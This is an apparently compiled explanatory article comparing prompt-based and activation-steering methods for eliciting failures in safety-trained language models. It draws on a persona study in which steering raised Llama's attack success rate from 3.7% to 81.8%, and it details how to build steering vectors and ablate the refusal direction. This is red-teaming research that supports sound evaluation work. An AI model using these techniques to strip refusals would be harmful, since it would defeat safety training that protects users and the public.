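# Comparing prompt-based and steering-based methods for eliciting failure modes in language models

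## Two ways to make a safety-trained model fail

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with malware, fraud or violence. The training that teaches it to refuse is called safety training. Developers typically show the model examples of refusals and reward the answers that human raters, or another model used in their place, prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer but does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to produce them, so evaluators look for conditions under which the model stops refusing.

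*Elicitation* is any procedure meant to bring out a behaviour that a model does not show by default. It may bring out a *failure mode*, a recognisable kind of unsafe behaviour such as complying with a harmful request or deceiving a user. One way to elicit failures is prompting, which works through the text that the model reads. Another is activation steering, which alters the numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes, without changing the text it is given.

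*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the model a persona, or personality profile, high in conscientiousness and agreeableness. In one condition, they used a short written description of someone organised, thorough, efficient, sympathetic, kind and warm. In the other, they pushed the model's internal activations towards the same two traits. They then gave it harmful requests drawn from a set of about 380. About 4% of the responses were unsafe with the written persona, compared with about 82% with the steered one.

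One of the requests asked for ways to plagiarise someone's work without getting caught. When the persona was written into the prompt, the model refused in one sentence and offered to help with something else. When the persona was induced by steering, the model called plagiarism a vital part of academic and professional work and started a numbered list. An evaluator who had only the first figure would have had little reason to worry about this persona.

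### How evaluators count failures

Both percentages are *attack success rates* (ASRs). An ASR is the share of responses that a *judge* labels unsafe, and the judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of such a test. A system L, with settings φ, receives a harmful prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ). The settings include any standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the output. The judge J takes the response and the prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. Over n prompts, then,

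$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i;\varphi);\,P_i\big).$$

An attacker in this scheme can rewrite P or tamper with φ, whereas steering changes L in the middle of the computation. Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that need the model's weights, because those require a different setup, so comparing a prompted ASR with a steered one goes beyond the cases they analyse. Their main warning still applies, which is that an ASR estimates the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed against a certain system, and two ASRs are worth comparing only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable.

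They explain this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the researchers counted survival after two years in one group and after three in the other, we can conclude very little about the treatments from the gap, however many patients they enrolled. Someone comparing attack methods can make the same mistake by using a different set of requests, number of attempts or definition of success for each method.

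Even when the quantities match, the measurement has to be valid. A judge that counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, would be consistent but useless. Real judges are better but still imperfect. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to sort model responses into safe and unsafe. Three people also labelled a sample of 100 responses and agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is a measure of agreement among the people, not a direct check of Llama Guard. On a larger sample of 1,500 responses, Llama Guard matched the majority verdict of three automated judges, including itself, 90.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift an ASR by some points, but could hardly turn 4% into 82% unless the judge goes wrong far more often on steered text than on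 ordinary text.

### From prompt to activations

Software first splits a language model's input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds several thousand numbers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

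Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total that passes from layer to layer at each token is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write its value after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big),$$

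where h₀ is the vector for the original token and the sum collects everything that the layers have added so far. After the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

A prompt enters this process at the beginning. A *system prompt* is text that a developer, or a business building on the developer's model, places before the conversation to set the assistant's role and rules. The written persona in the plagiarism example was a system prompt of about 50 words. An *adversarial prompt*, or jailbreak, is a request that someone has reworded or extended to get the model to comply when it would have refused the plain version. Both kinds consist of tokens, so they change the residual stream only through the model's own computation, as its trained layers turn the tokens into activations.

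Steering changes a model's activations while leaving its weights and prompt unchanged. As the model runs, the evaluator's code adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at certain layers, and the later layers compute from the altered values.

The idea of an *activation direction* gives such an addition its meaning. Each residual-stream vector h is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. A direction is an arrow φ in that space (not the φ used for the settings above). One can measure how far a point lies along the arrow, which is the projection φᵀh, or push the point along the arrow by adding a multiple of φ. If the arrow corresponds to a concept, the projection measures how strongly the concept is present, and the push should make the model behave as though there were more of it.

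The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples. They use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream along which they can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. Other structures that nobody has identified may also affect refusals.

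### Who can use which method

Prompting requires only the ability to send the model text. Members of the public using a finished product may be unable to edit its system prompt, but they can still put a role or a persona into an ordinary message. Steering requires changing the model's activations as it runs, which users can't do through a chat window.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. *White-box* access covers the weights, activations and gradients, as well as the ability to train the model further. *Grey-box* access lies between the two and gives a limited view of the internals. Hand-written attacks are possible at every level. Attacks on a model's internal activations, which include steering, are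 not possible in their scheme with ordinary grey-box access. Grey-box access can include a view of activations, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also lists inner neuron activations under it. An evaluator can monitor a model by reading its activations, but steering requires changing them.

A developer can let outsiders steer a closed model without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary procedures on the model through the developer's own systems but cannot copy its parameters. This requires the developer's cooperation, and outsiders usually get less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

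Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model such as Llama-3.1-8B and steer it, and no company can withdraw the copies. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations, in which the evaluator modifies the model itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about Meta's published accounts of its adversarial testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

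### What a failure is evidence of

A successful prompt is direct evidence of what a user could make the model do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts this among the merits of black-box audits, whose results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Those results apply to the system as the auditor found it, including its filters and settings. A filter in front of a deployed model can hide what the model would do without it, so a low ASR through a public interface may reflect the filter more than the model's training.

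A run of failed prompts is much weaker evidence, because there are too many untried inputs to search. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that prompting has uncovered is therefore only a lower bound on the worst it could uncover.

Steering shows what the model's internals permit. For the conscientious persona, the 82% means that Llama-3.1-8B can enter a state in which most of its refusals disappear, and that a vector built from examples of personality traits is enough to put it there. Someone who has downloaded the model can reproduce that state, but the 82% doesn't establish whether any typed message could produce it.

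Che and colleagues argue that steering a closed model is a useful test even if its users can never steer it. They compare this to engineering, where builders design for loads several times heavier than they expect. Evaluators could likewise test a model under more stress than a user can apply. They also offer some evidence. They trained versions of a Llama model to lose hazardous knowledge of biology, then tested them against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Versions that were vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, whether the tampering changed internal activations or involved further training.

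This supports using tampering as a warning sign, but it does not fully extend to persona steering. The strongest finding, that tampering can serve as a conservative estimate of what unseen prompt attacks would achieve, comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights rather than the activations. The experimenters also optimised their activation changes to break the model, whereas Li and colleagues built their vectors to express personality, without optimising them for attack. Finally, a correlation across models shows only which models are fragile overall. Two methods could produce the same ranking and still make a given model fail on different requests.

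### The questions behind the comparison

The gap between 4% and 82% raises three questions.

The two percentages show that one method succeeded more often than the other with one persona on one model. They don't show whether prompting and steering find different failures, meaning that each elicits failures, on particular requests or of particular kinds, that the other does not. If each does, an evaluator who uses only one method will miss some failures, however thoroughly they use it.

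A system prompt and a steering vector may both work by weakening the same refusal direction, in which case the vector might just have a stronger effect. Or they may interfere with different parts of the computation. Attack success rate can't distinguish these possibilities, because the judge sees only the finished response. Researchers have to compare the activations that each method produces and then intervene on them.

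Differences in difficulty between requests could explain the pattern. If a weak method gets past a model's safety training only on easy requests, and a strong method also succeeds on many of the hard ones, their ASRs will be far apart and their lists of failures will look different, even if the model has a single weakness that the strong method exploits more effectively. There is no obvious setting at which steering and persona prompting are equally strong, because the experimenter can make a steering vector as large as they like but can't scale a written persona in the same way.

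## How prompts and steering vectors are built and applied

Prompting and steering both leave the experimenter many small decisions, and any of these can move the attack success rate.

### Kinds of prompt

Persona and role prompts are the simplest kind. Li and colleagues wrote theirs from one template for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The template lists adjectives that go with a trait, describes that trait as notably high or low and the others as average, and instructs the model to express this personality without mentioning it. They did not search for wordings that would produce unsafe answers. An evaluator could do so by hand, rewriting the description and reading the model's replies, but this is slow. The harmful request is also undisguised, so the model can still recognise and refuse it.

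The wording of a prompt alone can change its ASR considerably. Li and colleagues gave a Machiavellian and a narcissistic persona the same scores on all five traits, so the two system prompts differed only in framing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Machiavellian prompt had an ASR of 23.5% and the narcissistic one 35.0%. Their steering method builds its vector from the five scores, so both personas got the same vector and the same ASR of 59.8%.

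Few-shot prompts add examples for the model to imitate. Li and colleagues used five short exchanges in which an assistant showed the trait in harmless settings, such as planning a project. The evaluator searches over examples by hand or with a program, and the model's context window limits how many fit. The examples can also have an effect of their own. With five neutral exchanges and no persona, the ASR was 2.8%, compared with 3.3% at the plain baseline. The difference is small, but it means that a few-shot persona does more than strengthen the system prompt.

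A fixed template is a block of text with a gap where the evaluator inserts each request. People usually find adversarial templates beforehand by trial and error, keeping the wordings that got past some model's refusals. Templates are easy to run and repeat, but they become less effective over time because developers can train their models to refuse the ones that become public. Researchers also use templates for ordinary persona prompts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) prompted models to show each of 50 behaviours with a single sentence assigning a role, followed by the question.

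In an automated search, a program proposes changes to the prompt, scores the results and keeps the changes that help. With white-box access, the program can use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a compliant answer. With black-box access, it has only the replies, so a judge scores them, and another language model may write the next version of the prompt. Such a search can take many queries for each request, and a program that optimises against a judge will also find responses that the judge mislabels. Text is harder to optimise than a vector because a program can only swap one token for another, whereas it can adjust a vector by any amount.

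Multi-turn pressure spreads the attempt to elicit a failure over a conversation. The attacker, who may be a person or another model, uses each reply to choose the next message, in effect searching over whole conversations. Conversations take more compute than single prompts and can eventually exceed the model's context window. They are also hard to repeat exactly, because one different reply can change the rest of the conversation. The evaluator must decide whether to judge only the final reply or to count a failure at any turn.

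All of these methods allow repeated attempts, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56). The real gain is usually smaller because attempts on the same request are rarely independent.

### Building a steering vector

Li and colleagues use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used two-option multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. Li and colleagues built 200 pairs of sentences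 for each personality trait, one sentence high in the trait and one low, and matched them for length, topic and grammatical structure.

The experimenter runs every text through the model and saves the residual-stream vector at its last token, at each layer of interest. They then subtract one member of each pair from the other and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

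where $h_i^{+}$ comes from the text that shows the trait and $h_i^{-}$ from its partner. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many pairs removes most of the accidents of individual pairs.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) that a steering vector built from 5 to 30 examples depended heavily on which examples they drew. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

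Li and colleagues next divided each vector by its length to get a unit vector, v̂, which has length 1 and the same direction. They reversed the sign of v̂ for the low end of a trait.

The experimenter also has to choose which layers to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and looked for the largest effect on held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues steered layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Bas and Novak steered only layer 15 of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

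Steering at the middle layer, as many experimenters do, can fail. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took prompts whose answer was London and steered two small models towards Paris. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on either model, but steering at a layer chosen with a diagnostic changed their answers. The diagnostic converts each layer's activations directly into next-token predictions and counts how often the right answer ranks first. Its highest value at any layer predicted how well steering could work across 24 families of concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa mainly tested single-token completions, such as the answer to a sum or the country a city belongs to. The middle layer worked in a small demonstration with refusal, so this problem may matter less for safety behaviour.

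The experimenter then runs the model on new requests and adds the vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here α is the steering coefficient. For a persona with several traits, Li and colleagues added one unit vector per trait,

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_{t} d_t\,\hat v_t,$$

where $d_t$ is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one. For the conscientious and agreeable persona both signs are positive. Two perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length √2, or about 1.41, and five add up to one of length √5, or about 2.24. At the same α, then, a persona with more traits will usually get a harder push. Steering several layers increases it further, because the additions accumulate.

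A coefficient means little without the steering strength, which is the size of the scaled vector relative to the activations it is added to. Li and colleagues used α = 1.0 for their main experiments and 4.0 for larger reasoning models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used unit vectors to make models refuse more, and settled on α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B but 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. The likely reason is that Gemma's activations are much larger, so a vector of the same length changes them less.

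Joad and colleagues chose the smallest coefficient on a short list that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead rescaled each vector so that a coefficient of α = 1 would move the average activation without a behaviour to the average activation with it. This puts the vectors on a common scale but does not match their strength to that of a written persona.

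Finally, the experimenter chooses which tokens to steer. Li and colleagues added their vectors at every token of the prompt and reply. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered only the last token. Steering the prompt as well as the reply changes how the model represents the request, which could matter if refusal depends on recognising that the request is harmful.

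An experimenter can also combine a vector with a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on the larger Llama 2 model for corrigibility, the willingness to let developers change the model. On average, the model gave the corrigible answer a probability of 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a system prompt encouraging it, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, steering slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

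### Adding a direction and removing one

CAA adds the same vector whatever the activation already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the method's main limitations, because the outcome then depends on how much of the behaviour was present beforehand. Directional ablation removes whatever is there. For a unit refusal direction r,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r.$$

The product h·r is the activation's projection onto r, so subtracting that much of r removes the refusal component. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token position. The chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions by default, but far fewer after the ablation.

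Take an invented activation with a refusal component of 3.0, and a unit persona vector v̂ whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.2. The persona vector points slightly away from refusal. Adding it with α = 4 gives

$$(h + 4\hat v)\cdot r = 3.0 + 4\times(-0.2) = 2.2,$$

whereas ablation would give 0. Whether 2.2 is low enough for the model to comply depends on what the later layers do with it.

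The experimenter could also bring the component down to 0 with the persona vector, but would need α = 15. A unit vector with a component of −0.2 along r has a component of √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98 perpendicular to r, so the activation would move 3 units away from refusal and about 14.7 units perpendicular to r. The perpendicular movement could alter the model's behaviour in other ways or disrupt its writing, which is one reason experimenters also test random vectors of the same length.

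If the activation had started with a refusal component of only 0.5, adding the persona vector at α = 4 would have lowered it to −0.3. Ablation would again have set it to 0.

Experimenters can also find a direction without averaging, by using an optimiser to adjust a vector until the model's outputs change as intended. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusal directions found this way with differences of means. For most models, the optimised directions were slightly better at making the model refuse harmless instructions. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have also learned steering vectors from unlabelled data.

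Joad and colleagues combined unlabelled and labelled data. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, then averaged the directions of the top ten.

How a vector is built affects what a comparison with prompting can show. Optimising a vector uses feedback from the model's outputs, much as automated prompt search does. Li and colleagues built both their persona vectors and their written personas without such feedback. If an evaluator compared an optimised vector with a hand-written persona, part of any difference in results would come from the optimisation.

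### Where steering breaks

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues tested CAA in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. For each question, they computed the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this with seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector pushes the model in the intended direction. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

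The answer letters explain part of this. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour when they built the vectors, but some vectors still worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Vectors meant to represent an attitude had apparently encoded something about the test format.

Braun and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven kinds worked on average, and none was clearly best. But steering shifted the scores the wrong way for about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

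They also found that vectors built from the same questions but different kinds of prompt could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vector an experimenter reports for a trait is therefore one of several possible vectors, even if these perform about equally well on average.

Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a vector would work. One was whether the differences within individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. The other was how cleanly the two groups of activations separated along the vector, which Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures with the index

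$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2\right)}}.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's positions along the vector. Braun, whose master's thesis uses the same model and 36 datasets, argues that many behaviours do not lie along one straight direction, so no single vector can capture them well.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045). But both results could be right, because Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the spread within each group, as d′ does, and they scored written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

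The studies measured shifts in answer scores on multiple-choice questions, and a shift may be too small to change the answer, so the results don't show that steering makes a model safer on a third of harmful requests. They do suggest that a steered model's ASR may average over requests that the vector affects in opposite ways, which matters when testing whether prompting and steering fail on the same requests.

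A larger coefficient doesn't solve the problem. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients made the model's writing worse, as judged by human readers and GPT-4, so they restricted the range. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient rose, the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero.

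Steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average covers all trials, so it may include coefficients that nobody would choose in practice. With steering, the quality of the trait depended on the target. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require knowledge about the person, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

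Garbled text is a problem for measuring ASR because safety classifiers are not designed to judge it. Li and colleagues read samples of their steered responses and report that the conscientious persona's unsafe answers at α = 1.0 were coherent and on topic. Responses became garbled mainly at higher coefficients, with personas built on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

The direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the best one for steering. Bajwa and Poesio compared the difference of means with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates examples with and without the behaviour, and the direction used is perpendicular to that boundary. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour in unfamiliar text,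 but the difference of means was better at steering. For sycophancy the result was reversed, possibly because of how they had built the examples.

Detection also worked best at later layers (20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy) than steering did (6 to 10 for both). Choosing the steering layer by detection accuracy would therefore have placed it about ten layers too late.

Bajwa and Poesio also measured the effect of steering in two ways, which did not always agree. The model either read a conversation and answered yes or no to whether the behaviour was present, or wrote its own reply, which another model scored from 1 to 10. With real conversations in the high-stakes test, steering at α = 2 moved the yes-or-no answer by more than the gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but the score of the written replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one vector at α = 1 raised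 the score of the replies from about 1 to 9.71, but their coherence fell to 2.88 out of 10. Each score averages only 24 replies, and nobody checked the scoring model against human raters. Still, the disagreement is large enough that an evaluator comparing steering with prompts should judge the written replies under both methods rather than rely on yes-or-no answers.

### The experimenter's choices

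Trying different layers and coefficients is also a form of search. An experimenter who tests 32 layers with seven coefficients each has tried 224 settings. If they report only the setting with the highest ASR, steering gets the same kind of advantage that a prompt would get from 224 rewrites.

| Choice | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Persona, role, examples or template. Framing alone separated ASRs of 23.5% and 35.0% for Li and colleagues. | Texts used to build the vector. Different prompt formats gave cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 for Braun and colleagues. |
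| Number of attempts | Rewrites, repeated samples and conversation turns for each request. | Vectors, layers and coefficients tried before settling on one, as well as repeated samples. |
| Layer | No choice, since text enters before the first layer. | One layer for Bas and Novak, five for Bajwa and Poesio and eight for Li and colleagues. Ablation often covers all layers. |
| Coefficient | No direct equivalent, although wording can make a persona milder or more extreme. | From 1.0 for Li and colleagues to 100 for Joad and colleagues. Full ablation has no coefficient. |
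| Token positions | Text in the system prompt, the user's message or earlier turns. | Every token, only those after the prompt, or only the last. |

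## The same personalities given by prompt and by steering

Li and colleagues say they were the first to give models the same Big Five personalities through both prompts and steering and compare how often the models failed. Earlier safety research on personas relied almost entirely on prompts, and it suggested that reckless or manipulative characters make a model more dangerous and that cooperative, rule-following ones should be safer. They tested whether this still holds when a steering vector produces the personality.

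### The experiment

Ten of the 25 personas set a single trait high or low and leave the other four moderate. Another ten combine two or more traits. For instance, the "Conscientious Cooperator" from the plagiarism example is high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the "Reckless Antagonist" is low in both. The last five are the three traits psychologists call the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), a composite of all three, and a neutral baseline persona.

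The 380 harmful requests cover eight domains: medicine, finance and law, code and cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, bias, and ethics and manipulation. Privacy and ethics have 40 requests each, and the others have 50 each. The researchers took or adapted the requests from published safety benchmarks.

They tested four standard chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the personas by system prompt, by few-shot prompt and by steering.

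The paper reports 5,568 judged conditions, 4,800 from prompting and 768 from steering. A condition is one persona, given to one model by one method and tested in one domain on one run. The prompted total is larger mainly because the researchers ran each prompted combination three times. These repeats add less than the count suggests, since the researchers had turned off random sampling and the results barely changed from run to run. Without the repeats, there are 2,368 conditions.

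Steering differed slightly between models. On Llama the eight steered layers were adjacent, but for the other models a formula in the paper's appendix spreads them over a wider range, from layer 20 to layer 42 of 62 on Gemma. The researchers also kept the coefficient at 1.0 on all four models, regardless of the size of their activations.

### Average failure rates

The table gives the average ASR over 24 personas, excluding the neutral one. The first column of figures shows the neutral persona's ASR when it was written into the system prompt.

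| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona in system prompt | Persona with examples | Steered persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama would rank as the safest of the four models if tested only with system prompts, but as the least safe by a wide margin if tested only with steering. System prompts produced the most failures in Gemma and both Qwen models.

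On Gemma, the average steered persona failed about as often as the neutral prompt, and all 24 steered personas had failure rates between 9.5% and 11.7%. On the larger Qwen model, the rates were between 1.5% and 5.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanisms of these two models are robust to this kind of steering. But the figures would look the same if the vectors had been too weak, or applied in the wrong layers, to change the models' personality. Llama is the only model on which the researchers measured how strongly the steered personality showed in ordinary replies.

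Prompting is more dangerous than steering on average for Qwen3.5-9B, but two personas are exceptions. The Competitive Achiever (high in conscientiousness and extraversion, low in agreeableness) had an ASR of 10.0% with a system prompt and 44.5% with steering. The Conscientious Cooperator's ASR was 7.5% with a system prompt and 23.5% with steering. Both are among the safer personas on that model when prompted, so an evaluator using only prompts could miss them.

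When the persona was in the system prompt, broadly the same personalities were dangerous on all four models. Low conscientiousness, narcissism and psychopathy had high ASRs on every model. Kind and orderly characters were mostly safe. The exception was the "Calm Authority", which is conscientious and agreeable like the Cooperator, but also low in neuroticism. Its prompted ASR on Gemma was 47.8%, compared with 12.3% for the Cooperator and 14.5% for low neuroticism alone. There was a similar jump on the two Qwen models. So even with prompts, a persona's ASR can't be predicted from how pleasant its traits sound.

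### What the examples add

The few-shot method usually produced fewer failures than the system prompt, although both include the same persona description. An example of a reckless character planning an ordinary project may make the character milder.

The control with neutral examples gave an ASR of 2.8% on Llama, which suggests a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Li and colleagues think that a few harmless exchanges cue the model's default helpful and harmless behaviour. They therefore treat few-shot prompting as a separate intervention and don't use it to isolate the effect of the persona.

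The researchers ran the control 25 times, once in place of each persona. With neutral examples and no persona description, the results should have been nearly identical, but the ASR was 9.1% in the low-conscientiousness slot and 0.6% in the Cooperator's. The researchers suggest that neutral examples can carry hints of personality. Alternatively, some trace of each persona may have remained in the prompts, in which case 2.8% overstates the ASR with neutral examples alone.

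In the main experiment, adding examples to the neutral persona lowered the ASR from 3.3% to 0.5% on Llama and from 10.7% to 1.2% on Gemma, with smaller drops on the Qwen models. This further supports the view that examples reduce failures by themselves, and it fits the averages in the table, where the examples helped a great deal on Llama and Gemma but only a little on Qwen.

### The reversal on Llama

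Li and colleagues most stress what they call the prosocial persona paradox. On Llama, the Conscientious Cooperator had an ASR of 3.7% with a system prompt and 0.3% with examples, the lowest few-shot ASR of any persona. Steering raised it to 81.8%, the highest of any steered persona. Low conscientiousness showed the opposite pattern, with the highest ASR when prompted and one of the lowest when steered.

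| Persona on Llama-3.1-8B | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High openness | 10.5% | 81.0% |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Low conscientiousness and agreeableness | 19.7% | 73.0% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% |
| Dark Triad composite | 31.3% | 66.2% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |

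Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism were the only two of the 24 personas that failed less often with steering than with a system prompt. The Cooperator ranks first by less than a point over high openness, but it stands out for the size of its change between the two methods. Across all the personas, the prompted and steered rankings on Llama are weakly negatively correlated.

According to the researchers, the reversal occurs partly because the vector for high conscientiousness points somewhat away from the refusal direction on this model. They also report that the reversal persists when they change the coefficient and when they try to match how strongly the personality shows under each method.

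Direction alone does not easily explain the results for one pair of personas in the table. The Reckless Antagonist is low in the two traits that the Cooperator is high in, so its steering vector is exactly the Cooperator's with the sign reversed. If steering with one vector makes the model less likely to refuse, steering with the other should make it more likely to refuse. Yet the Antagonist's steered ASR was 73.0%, not far below the Cooperator's, so something other than direction must have contributed to at least one of these figures.

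The Cooperator's reversal is not the product of a few unusual topics. It appears in all eight domains:

| Domain | High conscientiousness and agreeableness: prompt | The same: steering | Low conscientiousness: prompt | The same: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3.3% | 76.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Finance and law | 0.0% | 86.0% | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Code and cybersecurity | 14.0% | 98.0% | 60.0% | 28.0% |
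| Misinformation | 4.7% | 86.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Violence | 4.0% | 100.0% | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Privacy | 2.0% | 72.0% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Bias | 0.0% | 76.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Ethics and manipulation | 2.0% | 54.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% |

(The column averages differ by less than a point from the overall figures.)

In the violence domain, Llama Guard labelled every response from the steered Cooperator as unsafe. The smallest increase, for ethics and manipulation, was 52 points.

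The results for low conscientiousness are less consistent. Its ASR fell sharply with steering for violence, code, finance and medicine, barely moved for privacy, bias and ethics, and rose for misinformation, so Li and colleagues say it shows no systematic inversion. The evidence that a safe persona becomes dangerous with steering is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a dangerous one becomes safe.

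Averaged over all personas, failure rates were also highest in different domains under the two methods. On Llama, violence was among the safer domains for prompted personas, at 12.8%, but the second most dangerous for steered ones, at 77.4%. Bias had the lowest ASR of any domain under prompting, 6.8%, but reached 66.2% under steering. Ethics and manipulation ranked in the middle under prompting and was the safest domain under steering. Code and misinformation ranked high with both methods.

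### How the responses differ

The written replies differ in tone as well as in how often they are unsafe. The prompted Cooperator usually refused harmful requests politely and firmly. The steered version tended to reframe a harmful request as a legitimate task and then help thoroughly, much as it did with plagiarism. Li and colleagues suggest that the vector strengthens helpfulness and compliance enough to override the model's safety training, but they base this on reading the replies and did not measure it separately.

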